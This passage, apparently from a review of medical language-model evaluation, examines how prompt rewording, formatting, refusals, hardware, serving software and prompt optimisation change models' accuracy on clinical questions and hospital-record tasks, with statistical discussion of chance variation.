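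Physicians' advice also differed more between the two versions than the +0.8 suggests. The researchers left out about 9% to 27% of the cases because the majority answer had changed, most often on whether the patient could manage at home. Different physicians read the two versions, so some of these changes would have occurred without rewording. A second panel reading the original cases would have shown how many.

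MedGemma's stability means little at its level of accuracy. A program that always gave the more common answer to each question would score about 84% to 86%, and its answers would never change with rewording. Accuracy can also stay level while many answers change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that read pathology slides, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

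### Doubts about the rewordings

DeepSeek's results are hard to explain by sensitivity to gender or tone. On whether to see a clinician, its accuracy fell by 21 to 24 points under each of the four rewordings, whether GPT-4o had replaced "man" with "patient" or added "really" to a complaint. (The paper's summary gives the average fall on this question as 12.5 points, but its detailed results give 22.5, which is also the figure that produces the overall 14.2.)

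After GPT-4o removed the patient's gender, DeepSeek's balanced accuracy on this question (the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) dropped from 0.81 to 0.51, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

Accuracy fell by about the same amount whichever edit was made, which suggests a cause common to all four edits, such as something else GPT-4o did to the text or a difference in how the software ran the reworded cases. Missing data can't be the main cause. About a quarter of the answers expected from the models on the exam cases are missing without explanation, but DeepSeek's accuracy fell just as sharply on the forum posts, where almost none are missing. The study needed a control in which GPT-4o rewrote each case without changing gender or tone. Until someone runs one, DeepSeek's 14.2-point fall is weak evidence about this model.

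GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning. The prompt for a more emotional tone included the instruction to "emphasize symptoms slightly", which is close to the change in severity that Alkaeed and colleagues had forbidden. In one of the paper's examples, a cancer patient has had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. The version reworded to sound less certain contains the phrase "some difficulty swallowing", which could describe a milder problem. The physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions, but four of the five models recommended neither for the reworded one.

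The physicians' unchanged advice shows that the models went wrong on this patient. The two messages may still differ in meaning, because a yes-or-no answer can stay the same when a complaint becomes slightly milder or worse. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that real patients did not write the altered versions. Alkaeed and colleagues also used a language model to produce their rewordings, and they plan to test a small set written by people.

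### Typos, capital letters and extra spaces

Some edits avoid this problem because they don't require a language model to rewrite the message. Changing capitals or spacing, for example, can't make a symptom sound milder. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues used simple text rules to put patients' messages entirely in capitals or lowercase, or to add typos, exclamation marks or extra spaces. They also made the same four kinds of gender and tone change, this time using Llama 3 8B to rewrite the messages. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, on 61 cancer messages and 147 forum posts.

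They also subtracted chance variation, which Harada's study did not do. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their advice could change even when the message stayed the same. The researchers measured how often this happened by running the original messages again. The table shows how many percentage points more often the advice changed when the messages were altered.

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test, referral or other resource |
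|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Less certain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| More emotional tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that presentation alone can change medical advice, although the models tested are now old. The effect was modest for most edits and questions. Edits to the emotional tone had the largest effect, but they are also the most likely to have changed the meaning.

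In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same clinical trial summaries and asked both whether a treatment worked and whether it did not work. The two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When the models answered the positive question twice, they agreed with themselves only 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore had nothing to do with the wording, and without the repeat run the effect of rewording would have looked much larger.

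The 2025 study also reported that edits could harm women more than men, with about 7% more errors for female patients after spaces were added. The 2026 results mostly show no significant gap by gender, but the paper describes a consistent disadvantage for women with MedGemma. The model's accuracy on whether to see a clinician was 8.5 points lower for female patients than for male ones. After GPT-4o swapped the genders, accuracy was still 5.5 points lower for the originally female patients, who were now described as men. A bias against women should have reversed the gap, so the female patients' cases were probably harder for this model.

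### Too much care, or too little

A model that sends every patient to a doctor can look safe. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording the case often made this worse. In one case, a patient had stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. None of the five models recommended a test or referral at first, but all five did when the patient was reworded to sound less sure that the food was to blame. The physicians saw no need for a test or referral in either version.

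In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had found the same kind of large gap between models and 36 medical students. The students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never did. However, agreement among the students was low to moderate (kappa 0.2 to 0.4), so the right level of care was uncertain. The physicians in the 2026 study reportedly agreed much more (kappa 0.84), but this is hard to reconcile with their 90.5% accuracy against their own majority answer, which would imply a kappa of about 0.6.

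*The Medium is the Message* mainly warns that edits led models to recommend less care. After the emotional rewording, for example, the models wrongly advised patients to manage at home 5.9 points more often than in the repeat run. This result and the findings above can both hold, because that study compared each model with its own earlier advice, while the later ones compared models with people. A model that sends almost everyone to a clinic has little room to recommend more visits, so most of its changes will be towards less care, and it can still recommend more care overall than a physician would.

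Unnecessary visits and tests take up appointments that other patients need, while wrongly telling someone to stay at home can delay treatment for a serious illness. The 2025 study cautions that a given edit won't reliably push advice in one direction, so a hospital can't correct the problem by making the model more cautious in every case. It would have to count missed care and unnecessary care separately for each version of the wording it tests.

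## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Two wordings of a question can produce the same accuracy even when the model's answer to every case changes. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested four open-weight models on 100 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, using six wordings of the question. LLaVA-Med, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, scored 50% with every wording. But its F1 was 0 with the two wordings that offered "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" as options, and 0.67 with the other four. Because the images were evenly split, these scores are possible only if the model called every image healthy with the first two wordings and diseased with the other four, which is a flip rate of 100% between the two groups.

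### Scoring over many prompts

A test with one prompt gives one score out of a range. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, measured that range on a large scale. For 25 simple language and reasoning tasks, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write instructions, kept the roughly 200 per task that a human checker found correct, and ran up to 16 open-weight models, all now outdated, on about 100 examples with each instruction. They suggest reporting the best score when a developer will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the mean when the question is how well a model copes with different wordings. For a chatbot that has to do both, they combine the two:

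combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean))

On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction and 0.17 on average. Its combined score, which is the best score multiplied by one minus the gap between the two, was 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A model with a best score of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would get 0.57.

Running hundreds of prompts on every question is expensive. PromptEval, a method that Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tries each prompt on only a few questions and estimates the rest. In its simplest version, the probability that prompt i gets question j right is

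P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θ measures how good the prompt is and β how hard the question is. A prompt with θ = 0.5 has an 82% chance on an easy question (β = −1) and a 38% chance on a hard one (β = 1). The method can therefore allow for a prompt that happened to get hard questions. On MMLU it estimated the scores of 100 prompts accurately for about the cost of testing two, although the extremes needed more data than the median.

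This simple version assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. Sadrieh found that over half of the variation came from particular combinations of phrasing and question, which suggests that the assumption is often wrong. PromptEval can still estimate average accuracy well, but it can't reliably predict which patients would get a different answer if the prompt changed.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three figures for a model tested on several wordings of each question: strict accuracy (the share of questions it gets right under every wording), expected accuracy (its mean accuracy across wordings) and "any" accuracy (the share it gets right under at least one wording). The invented results below illustrate how much these figures can differ.

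| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Each wording scores 50%, so the mean, best and worst scores are all 50% and the spread is zero. Yet strict accuracy is 25% and "any" accuracy is 100%.

Strict and "any" accuracy both depend on how many wordings the researcher tries. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers with each paraphrase added, up to five. "Any" accuracy also rewards luck. A program guessing at random among four options would get 76% of questions right at least once in five attempts. This is a reason to be cautious about the argument in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) that many wrong answers on standard tests reflect only the wording,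 not a lack of knowledge.

Which figure a hospital needs depends on who writes the prompt. If the hospital fixes the instructions and only the patient's data vary, it needs the score for that one prompt. If doctors write their own prompts, the mean describes their typical experience, and Polo and colleagues suggest the 5th percentile (the score that only one prompt in twenty falls below) for users who know little about prompting. A patient would want to know whether the answer would have been right however the doctor had asked, and strict accuracy comes closest to measuring that.

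### How much spread comes from chance

With n questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of a measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 50% measured on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Suppose a researcher tests five equally good prompts, each on its own random set of 200 questions. The best and worst of the five results will differ by 2.33 standard errors on average, or about 8 points, even though the choice of prompt has no effect.

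Most studies, including Hariprasad's test of five prompt styles on 200 questions, use the same questions for every prompt. An unusually hard set of questions therefore lowers all five scores without changing the differences between them. The only questions that add noise to the comparison are those the model answers correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another. If any two of five equally good prompts differ in this way on 20% of the 200 questions, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 5 percentage points. If they differ on 10%, the expected gap is just under 4 points.

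These calculations also apply to a model that always chooses the most probable token. Its answers don't vary between runs, but another prompt might have scored best if the researcher had drawn a different 200 questions.

The McNemar test uses only the questions that the model answers correctly under one prompt but not the other. If the prompts are equally good, each such question is equally likely to favour either one. In both invented comparisons below, accuracy falls from 50% (100 of 200) to 45% (90 of 200).

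| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both prompts | 82 | 88 |
| Right with the old prompt only | 18 | 12 |
| Right with the new prompt only | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong with both prompts | 92 | 98 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance | 7.6% | 1.3% |

Suppose a new prompt lowers accuracy by 5 points on a set of 200 questions. If it fails 18 questions that the old prompt got right and fixes 8 that the old prompt got wrong, the drop could easily be luck. If it fails 12 and fixes 2, that is good evidence that the new prompt is worse. If the two prompts had run on different sets of 200 questions, the same 5-point difference would arise by chance about a third of the time. Readers can't use accuracy alone to tell these situations apart, so a study needs to publish its results question by question.

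The expected spread between the highest and lowest accuracy grows as more prompts are tested. Polo and colleagues ran 100 prompts on MMLU with 15 open-weight models. For most models, the spread averaged around 10 points within a subject but was fairly small when all 57 subjects were combined. Chance could produce much of this pattern. A subject has about 250 questions on average, and if switching between any two prompts changed whether the answer was correct on 10% of them, 100 equally good prompts would have a spread of about 7 points. Across all 14,000 questions, the spread would be about 1 point.

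Some of the most striking examples come from very small tests. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "omits" to "lacks" in a request for a word that omits a given letter, the accuracy of UltraLM 13B fell from 62% to 19%. Their scores for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one question per letter of the alphabet and a fall from 16 right answers to 5. Chance would not normally produce so large a fall in a single comparison, but they selected this pair as an example from a very large number.

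A test of all the prompts together avoids this problem. Mizrahi and colleagues ran one on each task and found significant differences between instructions on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions, but on only 7 of the 14 with instructions written by people. Those 14 tasks had 7 to 12 instructions each, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

Chance can also make a particular feature of the wording look important. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted 50 prompts for grading answers by six features, such as the assigned role and the choice of verb. Each feature appeared to account for 26% to 48% of the variation in how well different models agreed, but random groupings of the prompts appeared to account for just as much.

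### Unreadable answers and refusals

A change of wording can affect whether a model gives a usable answer. The next table shows Gemma 3 4B's results on McLaughlin and colleagues' 100 X-rays. Every prompt also asked for a one-word answer. The last column leaves out refusals, which include replies too vague to count as answers.

| Question | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
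| A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia | 56 | 38 | 6 | 60% |
| A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 | 47 | 1 | 53% |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56% |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 | 39 | 10 | 57% |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? (with a list of signs) | 41 | 14 | 45 | 75% |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 15 | 1 | 84 | 94% |

Refusals rose from 1% with the second wording to 84% with the last. Leaving out refusals gives a rise in accuracy from 53% to 94%, while counting them as wrong gives a fall from 52% to 15%. For the last wording, McLaughlin and colleagues report an F1 of 0.93 without refusals and 0.15 with refusals counted as wrong.

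Neither figure is a good guide to clinical value. The 94% is based on only 16 images. The other figure counts refusals as wrong, which treats them like missed or false diagnoses, although a doctor can tell when a model has refused but not when it is mistaken. Gemma did little better than chance on the two-option questions, so refusing may have been the more sensible response.

Asking for a one-word answer also reduced refusals. When McLaughlin and colleagues removed that instruction, MedGemma's refusals rose from 1% to 38% across four imaging tasks, and its correct answers fell from 68% to 36%. Refusals by LLaVA, a general-purpose model, rose from 0% to 72%. Gemma's results hardly changed.

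Unusable replies distort text-only tests too. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) gave six models 91 specialist questions about hormone disorders in children. When the prompt was slightly reworded, MedFound 7B's accuracy rose from 4% to 12%, but the number of usable answers also rose from 17 to 31. Meditron3 8B did about as well as the best models with the first prompt but produced no output with the second. Unusable replies may also partly explain Phi-3 Mini's drop under the physician role and MedGemma's under chain-of-thought prompting, since both studies tightly limited the length of replies.

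One remedy is to leave out prompts that break the scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five kinds of prompt but calculated the spread in accuracy from four, because the results for their changed format on one test reflected the scoring program. Leaving that format out makes the spread a better measure of the model's choices. A hospital whose software relies on the same kind of program would still want to know about the failures.

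### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring problem?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested four open-weight and three commercial models with 12 prompt templates. They scored the open-weight models' multiple-choice answers first by the probability the model assigned to each option, and then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the written reply matched the correct answer.

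On ARC-Challenge, option-probability scores for Gemma 2 9B ranged across the templates from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the written replies, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5, so 1.7 is more likely.) An older model, Llama 2 7B, showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 14 points under option-probability scoring and 2 with the judge, so models had apparently not become steadier with time.

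The reason may be that some templates label the options with numbers instead of letters, and others call for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", so the reply would often not begin with A, B, C or D.

Answers can also be graded without a language model. On mathematics questions, models showed about as little sensitivity to the prompt when graded by a program that recognised equivalent expressions as when graded by a language-model judge. Such judges can also be unreliable. D'Amario and colleagues planned to grade with GPT-4o but gave up because its judgments were inconsistent. When Polo and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, the ranking of four models changed in 36% of cases.

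Hua and colleagues' argument convincingly explains large accuracy spreads in studies that score by option probability while changing the labels or the requested answer format. It may also explain part of the 29-point spread that Su and colleagues found for Gemma 2 9B with different separators, although GPT-4o's written replies also varied widely.

The argument is weaker for other studies that kept the form of the answer the same. Alkaeed and colleagues also used option probabilities, but they reworded only the case and its question, not the options. A mismatch between the letters and the expected reply would have affected the original and reworded versions about equally, yet 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. Hager and colleagues scored written diagnoses and changed the order of the test results but not the instructions, and Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis still varied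 by 18 points.

Hua and colleagues' data also contain evidence of real sensitivity to the prompt template. Three students, rather than a scoring program, graded the replies to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, which was easy for Gemma 2, 86% of the questions were either right every time or wrong every time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% were. Whether Gemma 2 got the other 24 GPQA questions right depended on the template.

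### The same model on different computers

A hospital may test a prompt on one machine and use it on another. D'Amario and colleagues reran one of their prompts on a second computer with the same model files and main software library. The models always chose the most probable token. The computers used different versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics cards. The last column comes from their test of two slightly different prompts on a single computer.

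| Model | Change in accuracy between computers | Same answer on both computers | Same answer to both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | +4.4 points | 60% | 64% |
| Diabetica-o1 | −2.2 points | 63% | 52% |
| Diabetica 7B | +1.1 points | 75% | 70% |
| Meditron3 8B | +1.1 points | 45% | – |

None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant, but between a quarter and just over half of the answers changed. For three of the models, switching computers changed roughly as many answers as rewording the prompt. Many answers that change with the wording may therefore be so nearly tied with another answer that any small disturbance would change them, whatever the new words mean.

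D'Amario and colleagues attribute the differences to CUDA, but the graphics card also changed, from an L40S to an RTX 5090, so their test can't separate the two effects. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) provides evidence that the software alone can affect a model's computations. In Qwen2.5 7B, moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them.

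The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 101. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) explains that such differences decide the outcome when the two leading candidates are nearly tied.

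Changes are rarer when a model only has to pick an option. In *JET* (2026), switching from CUDA to another graphics interface on the same card changed 12 to 16 of 570 choices, depending on the model. D'Amario and colleagues asked for an explanation as well as an answer, and in a long reply one different token can change everything that follows. The overall conclusions may still hold when many outputs differ. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters on two graphics cards. About 58% of its outputs differed, but no accuracy figure changed by more than 1 point.

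Serving software can affect accuracy much more than rounding does. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran each of five open-weight models on one graphics card with six serving programs, keeping the prompt and temperature the same. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2% and 74.3%. The three Qwen models varied by less than half a percentage point on the same test.

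Two hidden defaults in Ollama caused much of the loss. It added an extra start marker to the prompt, and removing the marker raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points for the two affected models. It also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which harms step-by-step reasoning. Switching off this penalty raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by almost 12 points. The models in Harada's emergency cases also ran on Ollama. If the same penalty applied there, it could have made valid JSON harder to produce, because JSON repeats the same symbols.

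Readers often can't check such settings. Among 2,257 conference papers that used open-weight models locally and shared no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the serving program.

### With and without answer options

Most of the medical tests so far gave the model a list of possible answers, which a doctor seeing a new patient doesn't have. When Li, Sanchez and colleagues (*Green Shielding*, 2026) removed the answer options from 949 MedQA diagnosis questions, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 59.9%. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, so the drop may differ for open-weight models.

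Guessing explains part of the gap. If a model knew 59.9% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, it would score about 70%. Some of the remaining 12 points may come from recognising a diagnosis that the model would not have thought of by itself. Grading may also contribute, because a language model graded the open answers. Clinicians who checked a sample of such grades found that the grading models tended to reject diagnoses that were close to the reference answer.

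On MedXpertQA, a harder test, hiding the options lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, from 23.2% to 19.3%. But the result changed on 24.1% of the questions, with about 14% going from right to wrong and about 10% from wrong to right. Adding a sentence expressing worry and urgency to the open MedQA questions lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, but the result changed on 13.6% of them. Since Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, some of these changes would have occurred even with an identical prompt.

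Giving a model answer options doesn't always help it answer correctly. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, some models failed multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in their own words, at least when the prompt contained no solved examples. Small models may have trouble with the multiple-choice format itself.

It is also harder to decide what counts as a good answer to an open question, because a doctor often wants a list of possible diagnoses. Li and colleagues collected 2,697 real patient messages and had three commercial models draw up reference lists of plausible, highly likely and dangerous diagnoses for each. They then rewrote the messages as neutral case descriptions and gave both versions to five models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model. With the neutral version, the models suggested fewer diagnoses and a larger share of these were plausible, but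 they missed more of the highly likely and dangerous ones. A single score could not show both changes. In a check of 50 messages, two clinicians also agreed that the reference list of dangerous diagnoses was incomplete for ten.

### Choosing the best prompt on the test data

Reporting the best score from several prompts usually overstates how well that prompt works, because the highest-scoring prompt tends to be lucky as well as good. Suppose again that five equally good prompts are tested on the same 200 questions, and that for any two prompts, one is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions. The highest score will be about 2.6 points above the true accuracy on average. With 100 such prompts, it will be 5.6 points above. The lowest score will be too low by the same amount, so chance widens the spread between prompts.

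The effect is larger with fewer questions. Mizrahi and colleagues tested roughly 200 instructions on about 100 examples per task. At the same rate of disagreement, the best of 200 equally good instructions would appear almost 9 points better than the average one. This effect is far too small to explain Falcon's 57-point gap on the rhyming task, but it might fully explain a gap of 5 or 10 points.

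Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new examples. They did not do this in their own small test of commercial models, in which they narrowed the instructions down over three rounds and compared the winner with the original instruction. Most of the winner's score came from the final round, the same round used to select it. They report that 26 of 40 differences were significant by the McNemar test, but that test is valid only if the prompt was not chosen for its score on the same questions, so the true number is probably lower.

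The same caution applies to choices that researchers don't think of as selecting a prompt, such as adjusting the program that reads the model's answers or dropping a solved example from the prompt after looking at the results. Reusing new test cases also makes them less useful. If a team dislikes a prompt's results on those cases, edits the prompt and tests it on them again, it has begun to select on them too.

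## Developing a prompt for reading hospital records

Many of the jobs hospitals have in mind for language models involve sorting records that doctors have already written, or extracting facts from them, rather than making a diagnosis. Someone still has to write the prompt, and *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work that took with reports from two London hospital trusts.

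### Brain scan reports in London

The task was to decide whether a written report on a brain MRI described a normal or abnormal scan. A hospital could use the answers to have consultants check trainees' abnormal reports first. The line between normal and abnormal is partly a convention. Brain shrinkage, for example, counted as abnormal only if it was greater than expected for the patient's age. Two neuroradiologists spent six months labelling 3,007 reports, using criteria that an expert panel revised five times.

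Agarwal and colleagues developed the prompt using Mistral 7B and reports from King's College Hospital. The final version contained a short form of the labelling criteria, reasoning steps for the model to follow, a request for JSON, and six example reports with ideal replies, the most that would fit.

The researchers measured performance by balanced accuracy, here the average of sensitivity (the share of abnormal reports the model labels abnormal) and specificity (the share of normal reports it labels normal). About 41% of the King's reports were abnormal, so a program that labeled every report normal would have an ordinary accuracy of 59% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

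Revising the prompt raised Mistral's balanced accuracy from 86.4% to 94.9% on 436 development reports. Llama 3 70B scored 96.6% with the same prompt, but minor changes in wording lowered its score by up to 2.3 points. Agarwal and colleagues considered this loss clinically significant. If a 2.3-point loss came entirely from missed abnormalities, sensitivity would fall by twice as much, or 4.6 points, and the model would miss 46 more of every 1,000 abnormal reports.

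In the development set, however, a loss of 2.3 points amounts to only about 8 abnormal reports or 12 normal ones. It is also the largest loss they saw, so another rewording would probably cause a smaller loss.

The researchers then ran the finished prompt on 545 new reports from King's and 283 from Guy's and St Thomas', the other trust. Mistral scored 95.6% at King's, so its development score had not been due to chance, but it scored only 90.0% at the other trust. Llama 3 70B fell from 97.1% to 94.0%. Both models' scores dropped more between trusts than Llama's had dropped with the worst rewording of the prompt.

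The researchers needed 1,264 labelled reports to develop and check the prompt, even though people often choose a language model for such work because it needs no labelled training data.

### Symptoms in a short complaint

Zhang and colleagues, who had 12 open-weight models look for six symptoms in short complaints from Wuhan, were less concerned about prompt choice. They found small, inconsistent differences between their three prompts, with more noticeable gains for the smallest models, and suggest that hospitals may not need much prompt optimisation for this kind of task. The table gives F1 for five of the models and the average for all 12.

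| Model | Basic prompt, no role | Fuller instructions | Instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The three prompts' averages across models differ by at most 0.09, but the gap between the best and worst prompt for a single model was 0.17 on average. The averages are closer together because a prompt that helped one model hurt another. For example, the basic prompt was the best of the three for Qwen3 8B and by far the worst for Qwen3 1.7B. A hospital runs one model, so it needs to know the gap for that model.

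Some of these gaps come from the format of the replies. The scoring program treated any reply without readable JSON as a report of no symptoms. With the basic prompt, both Llama 2 models scored an F1 of exactly 0, the score they would get if the program could read none of their replies. Zhang and colleagues had adjusted the prompts on 50 separate complaints to make the output readable, but not to improve the model's judgement about symptoms.

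### Why extraction may be steadier than diagnosis

One of the Wuhan complaints reads "fever for 2 days, diarrhea three times per day with sticky stool". A model asked whether the patient has a fever can find the word in the text, so "yes" should be far more probable than "no". A diagnosis usually isn't in the text, so the model has to choose among several candidates. If their probabilities are nearly equal, rewording the prompt can change the answer.

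This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies gave the same models the same rewordings on both kinds of task. It also applies only when the record states the fact outright. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, the study from Lausanne, shows how much performance can fall when the fact has to be inferred. The researchers hid two invented sentences in French discharge letters, one naming a dinosaur and the other giving its colour, and asked the models for the colour. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 99.8%. When the models had to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 discharge letters, which requires judging what caused a symptom, the best F1 was 35%.

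Psychiatric notes require even more interpretation. In *clickBrick prompt engineering*, Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models read the admission notes of 100 patients in Dresden and decide whether each of 12 problems, such as depression, mania or poor sleep, was present. They started with a plain question and, in stages, added a professional role, a definition, labelled examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning. They also tested prompts with deliberate typing errors.

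Llama 3.1 70B had an average balanced accuracy of 56.2% with the worst prompt for each problem, 76.4% with the plain question and 82.8% with the best prompt. The 26.6-point range is larger than a hospital would normally see, since the misspelled prompts were the worst for five of the 12 problems. The researchers also picked the best and worst prompts on the same 100 patients, which widens the range. Step-by-step reasoning worked best for seven problems, but three labelled examples were significantly better for aggression and self-harm. The newer gpt-oss 120B varied less between prompts, and its best prompt beat the plain question only for depression.

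The models tended to be more accurate on problems where the three human raters agreed more (a correlation of about 0.6 for both models). Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.18 for self-endangerment to 0.73 for suicidality. When people can't agree on what counts as a given problem, the correct answer is uncertain, and a prompt can only move the model towards one interpretation of the notes.

Better extraction also improved diagnosis prediction less than one would expect from the extraction accuracy figures. Verhees and colleagues used the 12 extracted answers to predict the diagnosis at discharge for 2,520 admissions. Balanced accuracy was 76.2% with answers from Llama's best prompts and 71.9% with answers from its worst.

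### Letting a program revise the prompt

Agarwal and colleagues revised their prompt by hand, but software can also do this. *DSPy* (2023) presented a programming framework that optimises a prompt's wording automatically. *GEPA* (2025) added a method in which a language model reads the mistakes and rewrites the instructions.

1. A person writes a starting prompt and divides the labelled cases into three sets, for feedback, selection and final testing.
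2. The program runs the prompt on a small batch of feedback cases and scores the replies.
3. A second model, called the reflector, reads the replies together with the correct answers and proposes a new prompt.
4. The program scores the new prompt on the selection cases. It keeps the prompt if it does better than the others on at least one case, even if its average is lower.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes combining parts of two prompts it has kept, and finally chooses the one with the best average on the selection cases.
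6. The researcher freezes that prompt and runs it on the test cases, which neither model has seen.

The rule in step 4 keeps useful instructions that would otherwise be lost. Suppose one prompt catches most wrong drugs, and another has a lower average but is the only one to catch a wrong diagnosis. A program that kept only the prompt with the best average would discard the second prompt, while GEPA keeps both and can merge them. Step 6 is necessary because the winner's score on the selection cases is partly luck.

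*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) applied GEPA to MEDEC, a task in which a model decides whether a medical text contains an error. The feedback and selection cases came from exam-style texts. The test cases were 597 more of these texts and 328 real notes from University of Washington hospitals, with errors that annotators had inserted. The table gives accuracy in percent.

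| Model | Exam-style texts, before | After | Hospital notes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 60.2 | 70.0 | 53.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.5 | 67.3 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 | 61.5 | 53.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.1 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 50.0 |

The four larger models improved on both sets, and three of them gained more on the hospital notes, which were not used in the optimisation. This is good evidence that the new prompts were not just fitted to the exam-style texts. The two smallest models did not improve and stayed close to guessing. Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6% on the two sets combined, compared with 69.0% for the optimised Qwen3 32B.

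Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the starting prompt, which asked for errors without defining how serious a fault had to be to count, Qwen3 32B flagged 76% of the correct exam-style texts as wrong. One optimised prompt, written for GPT-5 and printed in full in the paper, states that "acceptable practice variations are not errors" and limits corrections to what is clearly wrong. After optimisation, the models missed slightly more real errors. A hospital that cared more about missed errors than about false alarms would have to build that preference into the score, because the program improves whatever the score measures.

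*AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with MedGemma 27B. The model had to find passages where a nurse openly said that something was unknown, such as "I don't know his allergies". GEPA raised its F1 from 0.43 to 0.80 on unseen transcripts. The model found 80% of the passages both before and after, but the share of its reported passages that were correct rose from 30% to 80%. The test set seems to have held only about ten such passages, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

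On a broader task that included vague or hedged statements, MedGemma improved only from 0.14 to 0.20. The two nurses who labelled these transcripts barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.12). All the transcripts were artificial, and real handovers are likely to be messier.

### A simpler prompt may do as well

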